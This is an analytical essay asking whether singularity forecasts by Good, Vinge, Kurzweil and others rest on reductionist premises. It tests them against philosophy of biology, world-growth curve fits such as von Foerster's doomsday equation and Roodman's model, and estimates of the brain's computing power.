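# Do forecasts of a technological singularity depend on reductionism about biology and computation?

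## What the forecasts predict and what reductionism means

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which machine intelligence drives technological progress too fast for humans to keep up with or control. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in print in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant very rapid ordinary progress. Later writers linked the idea to machines that think, but they disagree about what the event consists of.

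### Three versions and their dates

The oldest version is a short argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument contains no date and no theory of the mind, but Good supplied both separately. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural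 circuitry. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since other machines would design them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's runaway and treated the singularity as a limit on prediction. In his view, a forecaster can say roughly when it will come, but not what life will be like afterwards. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues for this by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than human would make another jump of that size, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge listed four routes to the singularity: computers that "wake up", networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

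The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most popular form in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, centred on a merger of people with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeats the forecast and gives more detail about the merger, predicting that people will connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will stay finite. He still predicts that it will happen in 2045, a date he derived from the falling price of computation.

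The three forecasts describe different events, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007 that they conflict. Someone who believes with Vinge that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds cannot consistently accept Kurzweil's timetable, which runs decades beyond that arrival. Kurzweil also expects people to keep up because they will be enhancing their own minds as the change happens, but Good's argument does not imply that they will.

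The table also includes Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose estimates of the brain's computing power influenced both Vinge and Kurzweil. He published a date in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and ten years later he postponed it.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, then an intelligence explosion | Before the end of the twentieth century |
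| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | By 2010 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI; intelligence far beyond human | By 2040; by 2050 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated 2024 | AI that passes for human in a text conversation; the singularity | 2029; around 2045 |

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies, including Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, declared that the singularity had begun (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026).

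### The charge, and how much of it Kurzweil accepts

Critics of these forecasts, including the mathematician Athanassios Fokas, object that forecasters make two reductionist assumptions. The first, the physics premise, is that every biological process, including thinking, reduces to physics. The second, the computation premise, is that people can state every problem as a computation and that a machine can then solve it. The critics argue that if brains do something that physics or computation cannot capture, faster computers will never produce a mind and the singularity will not happen.

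Kurzweil accepts a good deal of this description. In the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks how far the laws of physics allow computers to improve, which he thinks matters because computation "underlies the foundations of everything we care about", including the economy and human creativity. He then describes human intelligence as based on computational processes that people are learning to understand. Elsewhere in the book he calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He argued against William Dembski, a critic who reasoned from theism, that patterns of matter and energy are enough to explain what human intelligence can do. His 2024 book begins with a history of the universe in six stages, from physics and chemistry through life and brains to technology and beyond, with each stage emerging from the information processing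 of the one before.

But some of what Kurzweil wrote in 2005 does not fit the charge of reductionism well. The biologist Michael Denton had objected that organisms are wholes, with properties that nobody can find by studying the parts in isolation. Kurzweil agreed that such properties exist and replied that machines can have them too. He called Denton's remark that nobody can work out a whole cell from its genes alone "essentially correct", adding that the genes are only one part of the system. He also did not dispute that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve certain broad classes of problems, but he answered that people cannot solve them in general either.

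So Kurzweil holds that brains are physical and that thinking is computation, but he does not hold that machines can solve everything. This position cannot be stated in terms of the critics' two premises alone, because "reduces to physics" and "every problem is a computation" each combine several claims.

### Three senses of reduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes the basic question about reduction as whether one science, usually the one that studies smaller things, can supply the explanations, concepts or methods of another. Philosophers distinguish at least three kinds of reduction. Sickle-cell disease, an inherited disorder in which red blood cells bend into a crescent and block small blood vessels, illustrates the differences.

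Ontological reduction is the view that living things are made only of physical parts that obey physical laws. Applied to the disease, it means that a patient's red blood cell is made only of molecules, with no added life force. Few biologists today would dispute this view.

Methodological reduction is the research policy of studying living things by studying their smallest parts. It worked extremely well for sickle-cell disease. In 1949 the chemist Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced the disease to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A few years later Vernon Ingram found the fault, a single changed amino acid in one of the two kinds of chain that make up the protein. The same policy can fail for another disease, but neither success nor failure would show what organisms are made of.

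Explanatory reduction is the view that biology can in principle be explained or predicted from the laws of physics. Chemistry explains why the altered haemoglobin in sickle-cell disease clumps together and bends the cell. It is less clear that chemistry explains why the sickle-cell gene is common in parts of Africa and rare in northern Europe. The usual explanation is that people who inherit one copy of the gene resist malaria, so the gene spread where malaria was common. This explanation relies on survival and inheritance, and it also applies to several chemically very different genes that spread for the same reason.

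A defender of explanatory reduction will argue that people, mosquitoes and parasites are all physical objects, so a large enough physical calculation would yield the frequency of the gene. An opponent can accept this and still object that the calculation would not explain the frequency, because it leaves out what the chemically different genes have in common. The two sides agree about every molecule in the patient's blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls this kind of reduction epistemic, it does not follow from ontological and methodological reduction, even together, and is the most controversial of the three among philosophers of biology.

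The critics' physics premise can mean either the ontological view or the explanatory one, and arguments about the singularity often switch between them partway through. The brain could contain only matter even if nobody can derive its behaviour from physical law. Critics therefore can't refute the ontological view by showing that biology can't be derived from physics, and forecasters can't establish the explanatory view by pointing out that the brain contains only matter.

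### Four claims inside the computation premise

The computation premise needs the same treatment. At least four claims go under that name.

- Organisms can be simulated: a computer can model a living thing closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
- Minds are computations: to think is to run a certain kind of program, so whatever runs the program thinks.
- Machines can match human performance at the tasks that drive technological progress, by whatever means. This is the performance premise.
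- Every problem has a computable solution: for any question there is a procedure that a machine can follow to the right answer.

A person can easily hold some of these claims without holding the others. Meteorologists simulate storms without supposing that a storm is a computation. A phone's route planner finds a route across a city at least as well as a taxi driver does, without anything like the driver's memory of streets.

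The claim that every problem has a computable solution is much stronger than the others. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. If a computer simulated every molecule of a programmer who is very good at spotting programs that run forever, the simulation would miss the same ones she would, so Turing's problem would remain unsolved.

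If her thinking is instead a computation, Turing's proof applies to her as well, and the claim that everything is computable is no better supported. If a company built a machine that found faults as well as she does, by methods she would not recognise, the machine could take over her job and perhaps help design its own successor. It could do this even though, like her, it could not decide every case.

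Each of the weaker claims can therefore be true even if the strongest is false. Turing's theorem shows that the strongest claim is false as worded, so critics are right to reject the computation premise in that form. Whether any forecaster needs that form remains open. Good's argument, for example, requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which is a case of the performance premise.

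### Dreyfus's four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the earliest systematic list of what AI researchers take for granted. He argued that the field's optimism rested on four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works in discrete steps, with neurons acting roughly as on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is more modest: formal rules can capture intelligent behaviour, whether or not people follow those rules. For example, a physicist can write equations for keeping a bicycle upright, even though a child riding one doesn't solve them. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others, so a programmer could give them to a machine one at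 a time.

Despite its name, the ontological assumption has little to do with ontological reduction. Dreyfus accepted that human bodies obey the laws of physics, but he doubted that human know-how can be broken down into facts and rules.

The psychological assumption is close to the claim that minds are computations. The epistemological assumption bears on the performance premise, since a machine could follow the rules if somebody wrote them. In Dreyfus's day, writing rules looked like the main way to build an intelligent machine, because researchers mostly wrote their programs as explicit rules. Today's systems learn from examples instead. A trained network is still a formal procedure in the mathematical sense, but nobody had to write down what people know in order to make it. An assumption that is essential to one way of building a machine may not matter to another, so it is risky to infer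 what a forecast needs from what its author believes.

### The dependence test

A more direct method, the dependence test, is to deny a premise and see how the forecast changes. The forecast may no longer follow, it may keep its conclusion but change its date, or it may be unaffected. If it is unaffected, it never needed the premise, however firmly the forecaster believed it.

A baker in the 1850s might set dough to rise at eight in the morning and predict that it will double by ten. She believes that her yeast is fresh, that the kitchen will stay warm, and that fermentation is a chemical decay in which living things play no part. The chemist Justus von Liebig held that last view, which Louis Pasteur was about to attack. If the yeast is spent, the dough will not double. If the kitchen is cold, it will still double, but nearer noon. If Pasteur is right about fermentation, her prediction is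 unaffected, because she bases it on the hundreds of loaves she has made and not on her theory of yeast.

A forecast that falls in this sense has lost its support, but it may still come true for another reason.

Vinge applied something like this test to his own forecast. He mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human understanding does things no algorithm can do, and the philosopher John Searle, who argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. If either is right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He expected the same result if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware of 1993 short of the brain's computing power by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge thought that such a shortfall could prevent a singularity rather than only delay it, because engineers would need machine intelligence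 to manage ever more complex chip designs, and without it the hardware trend would level off before closing the gap.

Vinge was probably too quick to group Penrose with Searle. If Penrose is right, people can do some things that machines cannot, and Good's intelligence explosion fails if designing better machines is one of them. Searle's argument does not limit what machines can do. A machine that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, could still design a better machine, so Good's argument survives. Vinge's own version is more vulnerable to Searle's objection because he had tied runaway progress to computers that "wake up". But Vinge also described a route to the singularity through the biological improvement of human intellect, which neither critic's argument rules out because it does not require a thinking machine.

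## Forecasts from the curve of world growth

A forecaster can predict the date of a singularity by fitting a formula to past growth and extending it, without any theory of minds or machines. Whether the formula gives a date depends on the kind of growth.

### How a growth curve yields a date

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the example of bacteria with unlimited food, which double every few hours. Their growth follows the equation dN/dt = rN, where N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the speed at which it grows, and r is a fixed rate. The population becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

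Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with size. The simplest case is dN/dt = kN², where k is a constant. A population twice as large then grows twice as fast in percentage terms and adds four times as many members a year. Rearranging the equation to dN/N² = k dt and integrating gives

N = C/(T − t)

where C is 1/k and T is a date that depends on the starting size. As the year t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and N passes every limit.

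Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With a century to go, the population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The percentage growth rate at time t is 1/(T − t), so a population growing at 2 per cent a year is 50 years from T.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied this mathematics to the human population in a *Science* paper titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The flies compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as the bottle fills and finally levels off in an S-shaped curve. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population can act as a stronger coalition against nature, improve its living conditions and grow faster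 still.

They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost the same as the simple case above. It typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent, a good fit for two thousand years of patchy records. The authors calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population figures available to him.

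The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, but the forecast's margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen explains that the day was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
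| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found it still ahead in 1994. *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be ‘Doomsday’* (MacEachern, 2026) puts the turning point at about 1993.

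But the growth rate began to fall long before the population dropped behind the formula. It peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, when the formula required about 14 per cent. The formula implies growth of only about 1.5 per cent in 1960, so the faster growth of the following years put the population ahead of the forecast, and that lead took a generation to disappear. Anyone who judged the forecast by population in 1987 would have thought it a success, although the rise in the growth rate on which it depended had ended two decades earlier.

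Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but not of the whole paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, as MacEachern notes, without any such mechanism. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, reads the whole exercise as tongue-in-cheek. On this reading, its larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt.

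### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth slowed, but economic growth slowed much less. For most of history, better farming led to more people at roughly the same standard of living, but in the past century or so it has increasingly led to richer people with smaller families. A forecaster can therefore try to keep using the curve by measuring output instead of population.

Roodman (2020) did this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars and end at about $74 trillion. The starting figure is a guessed population of 4 million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Since most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800,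 the series is for most of its length a population estimate expressed in dollars, and so is less independent of von Foerster's data than it looks.

Roodman also wanted a model that allowed for events such as the Black Death. In the equation, growth can speed up as output rises, and random shocks have effects that carry forward. Simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE differ widely. In one, the economy takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not taken off by 5000 CE.

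Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it did not. Starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way, and a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that this never happens.

That near-certainty assumes that the equation is right, because the calculation covers only random shocks and errors in estimating the equation's parameters. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next real figure with the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, so the model does not fully account for the industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing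 by nearly 4 per cent a year. It would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year from 2019 to reach the $500 trillion that Roodman's smooth curve gives for 2037.

Roodman still does not dismiss the curve as a coincidence, because standard economic theory produces a similar acceleration once an economy can invest in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so over the next generation each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. This triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36.

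In the economist Robert Solow's growth model, labour and technology instead grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes, and growth settles to a steady pace. Whether growth keeps accelerating therefore depends largely on whether extra output produces extra workers and ideas.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the equation stops being accurate sometime before then. The equation also ignores the time new inventions take to spread. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the long-run path of the economy is unstable and could lead to a boom, a collapse or some mixture. If the historical pattern continues, Roodman expects another economic explosion, with AI as its most plausible cause.

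### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil drew a different kind of curve in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its points are events he considered major steps in biological and technological evolution, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution has been accelerating all along.

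The biologist PZ Myers objected that the choice of events was arbitrary, especially in the early part of the chart. Someone choosing the milestones can make them fit the line by combining several steps into one to create a long gap, or listing them separately to create short ones. Kurzweil had already tried to answer this kind of objection in the book by plotting 15 lists of important events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ on particular events but show the same overall trend.

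This is a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit the conclusion, but it does not address a bias that all 15 lists could share. People who write histories of the world tend to include more detail about recent times. If a historian names one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1700 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, ending in 1700. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that because the chart measures time back from the present, it will show a singularity in the near future whenever somebody draws it.

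The axes also make the points look more like a straight line. The gap between an event and its successor can never be longer than the time from that event to today, so no point can lie above the diagonal. On a chart that runs from billions of years to decades, a point that is wrong by a factor of two barely looks out of place. Von Foerster's fit is less vulnerable to both problems because its points are population estimates, which nobody selected for importance, and the fitting procedure could put T in any year.

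Theodore Modis, a physicist who specialises in forecasting, had assembled most of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used, but drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would now decline. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the milestones alone can hardly show which curve is right. Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new one to take over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. A list of past inventions can offer only limited support for that prediction.

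Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on the price of computation, so if he lost this dispute, he would have to give up an argument that change is accelerating in general, but not the date.

### Applying the dependence test

Neither von Foerster's fit nor Roodman's relies on a premise about cells or brains. The 24 population estimates and the formula would be the same even if living things turned out not to obey the laws of physics, or if human thought turned out to do things that no algorithm can. People's ideas drove past growth, but neither fit depends on how people came up with them.

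Extending the curve into the future is harder to justify, because part of the mechanism behind it has stopped working. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that growth accelerated over most of the past 10,000 years because extra output led to more labour as well as more capital and better technology. In this account, growth has been steadier for the past 150 years because of the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, after which extra output no longer led to extra people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this change as the cancellation of a singularity, and suggests that AI could revive the singularity by turning money into researchers.

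That suggestion is the performance premise with a condition about cost. Machines have to do the work that additional people used to do in producing ideas, and do it cheaply enough that a richer world can afford many more of them. If they cannot, new ideas will still depend on the number of people available to produce them, and the forecast of runaway growth loses its support. Drawing more of the existing population into research would help only until there was nobody left to recruit. A return to large families would restore the old mechanism, but United Nations demographers expect population growth to keep slowing. If machines can do most but not all of the work, the part left to people will limit the pace and delay any explosion.

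The critics' arguments about minds therefore matter to this forecast only if they show that machines cannot produce useful ideas. Penrose's argument might show that, but Searle's would not, and the same is true for Good's intelligence explosion.

Even if the performance premise is true, the date is less well supported than the conclusion. Roodman's 2047 is based on a history in which people did the inventing, and people take decades to raise and train. Machines that did the same work would multiply at a rate that depends on their price and on the supply of chips and electricity, none of which appears in the data. They might bring the explosion well before 2047 or long after it. To estimate the date, a forecaster has to model how advances in AI speed up further AI research.

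## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Kurzweil arrived at his date of 2045 by comparing computers with brains. He estimated how many calculations a human brain performs each second, projected the falling price of computing, and chose the year in which newly built machines would have far more computing power than all human brains combined. Unlike the fits to past growth, this calculation needs a number from biology. A critic who thinks Kurzweil oversimplified the brain can replace his number with a larger one and see how far the date moves.

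### Kurzweil's calculation

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the capacity of one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He rounds the world's population up to ten billion, or 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity.

In 2005 the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. He also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ times $1,000, so the machines bought in one year would perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together.

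Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity because he thought it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The machines made in one year would then together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total. He therefore chose 2045 as the date of the singularity.

Forecasting researchers at AI Impacts reconstructed this argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found several gaps. The most serious is that Kurzweil does not justify the factor of a billion. It might serve as an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened, but he does not explain why machines that matched all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. He also compares the machines made in a single year with all the brains alive at the time, although this matters little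 if computers last only a few years.

The forecast also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which means 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil believed in 2005 that it was doubling about once a year and that the doubling time was shrinking. If it doubled once a year from 2032, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2062.

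### Where the figure for one brain comes from

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the brain by scaling up from small parts of the nervous system whose work engineers could already imitate. The first estimate is Moravec's. Part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. Moravec had spent decades building vision systems for robots and judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions per second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this piece of retina, so the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

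The second estimate uses software by Lloyd Watts, an engineer who modelled human hearing. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The third estimate comes from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

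Kurzweil took the agreement between these figures as a sign that they were about right, and raised them to 10¹⁶ to be safe. But all three come from regions that deal mainly with the senses or movement, so their agreement is weak evidence about the regions that people use for planning and reasoning.

He reached a similar number by counting connections. In an interview published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, based on 10¹⁴ connections each acting 200 times a second. In the 2005 book he adds that a faithful model of what happens at each connection might take a thousand calculations every time it acts, which raises the total to about 10¹⁹. He treats this as an upper bound, relevant to copying a particular person's mind. He thinks a machine needs far less detail to match what brains can do, just as an artificial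 pancreas measures glucose and releases insulin without simulating pancreatic cells.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second but still predicts a singularity in 2045. A hundredfold cut should have made the date several years earlier, even at the fast rate of progress he assumed. The date evidently depends less on the biology than his calculation suggests.

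The most thorough survey of such estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), which drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Estimates based on modelling the brain's known mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina or the visual cortex, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the relevant part of the visual cortex does.

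The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but thinks a machine is unlikely to need more operations than the limit allows. Overall, Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent.

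AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around, rather than how fast they do arithmetic. It estimates that the brain sends between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second. The low end is about what the best supercomputer at the time achieved on this measure, and the high end is thirty times that. Carlsmith mentions this method but did not check its results.

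### What the estimates may leave out

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends a brief electrical spike along another fibre. In the simplest models, the cell adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. If dendrites do calculations of their own before the signals reach the cell body, these models underestimate how much the brain computes.

There is good evidence that they do. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendrites that respond most strongly to input just above a threshold and more weakly to stronger input. Such a dendrite can detect when exactly one of two inputs is active, which a single unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do. The review also recounts a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed an artificial network of at least two layers to predict the firing of one neuron.

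In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) describes a network from that work with seven layers and 9.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed a network of this size, and a computer updated every network once a millisecond with two operations per parameter, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is 200,000 times Kurzweil's 2005 figure and 200 times his upper bound.

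Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares networks trained to imitate a human neuron and a rat neuron from the same layers of the cortex. At every depth tested, the networks predicted the human cell less accurately. The paper attributes this to human cells' larger and more intricate dendrites, whose receptors respond more steeply to their inputs.

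But the size of a network that imitates a neuron doesn't show how much computation the neuron requires, because a better-designed model might imitate it with less. Kim and colleagues tested this with a detailed model of a cell from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. They gave it the kinds of signals it might receive while an animal ran round a circular track. For voltages below the level at which the cell fires, a simple two-layer model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation at the cell body, about as much as a deep network did.

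The remaining 4 per cent mattered because the simple model missed small spikes that began in the dendrites, and these had a disproportionate effect on when the whole cell fired. Adding more layers of the same kind did not solve the problem. Units whose response could rise and then fade while the input continued captured these spikes much better, though still imperfectly. So the simplest models of a neuron leave out something important, but capturing it may not take millions of parameters.

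The standard account leaves out more than dendrites. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and biologists used to think that the most important of these, the glia, only kept the neurons healthy. Some evidence now suggests that glia also help process information. Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and influence many cells at once. Carlsmith lists both glial and chemical signals among the omissions, along with electric fields and possibly blood flow.

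People can easily overestimate how much neglected mechanisms would add to the total. If every non-neuronal cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would only double. Slow-spreading chemical signals also need updating less often than electrical spikes. To raise the estimate a thousandfold, a neglected mechanism would have to involve a thousand times as much computation as all the known ones together. This remains possible, since neuroscientists do not know what most of the brain's circuits do.

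### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil expected objections of this kind and argued that they hardly matter. He wrote that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come about 8 years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21. These delays are short because a thousandfold improvement takes only 10 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 10 years, but Kurzweil estimated about 8 because he expected the doublings to speed up.

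Gains in computing power per dollar have not sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found doubling times of 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the fastest ones. Over the longer term, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, computing power for a given price has grown 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, which works out at one doubling every year and a half.

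In recent years, performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The rate after mid-2024 alone matches the one Kurzweil reported in 2005, but it is still slower than a doubling every five months.

| Underestimate of the brain | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay if price-performance doubles every 2 years | Delay at the measured 1.7 years (range) |
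|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8 years | 20 years | 17 years (14–23) |
| 1 million times | 15 years | 40 years | 34 years (28–46) |
| 1 billion times | 21 years | 60 years | 51 years (42–69) |

Anyone can now redo the calculation with measured prices. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, where one operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit-operations. At 16-bit precision, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, counting only the price of the chip and assuming it ran at full speed. Kurzweil's chart showed 10¹⁶ for 2025, about a hundred times as many.

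The next table starts from the measured price and assumes a doubling every 1.7 years. It keeps Kurzweil's figure of $1 trillion in annual spending, about four times what buyers were spending on AI chips at the end of 2025.

| Operations per second for one brain | One year's machines match all human brains | They exceed all human brains a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Kurzweil, 2024) | 2032 | 2083 |
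| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2043 | 2094 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil's upper bound) | 2060 | 2111 |
| 2 × 10²¹ (a large network for every neuron) | 2073 | 2124 |

Biological complexity moves the date by about four decades from the top of the table to the bottom, while Kurzweil's unexplained factor of a billion moves it by five. No row comes close to 2045 under his own definition of the singularity, even with his lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. A forecaster who thought that matching humanity's computing power was enough could still use his 2005 figure to defend a date near the middle of the century.

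A more complex brain would therefore push back the predicted date without refuting the forecast, as long as computing keeps getting cheaper. Kurzweil argued that the physical limits on computing are distant, since a kilogram of matter could in theory perform around 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. But manufacturers may not approach those limits at a steady pace. If prices stopped falling before machines matched the brain, the forecast would fail. Vinge feared this might happen if neurons proved much more powerful than he had assumed.

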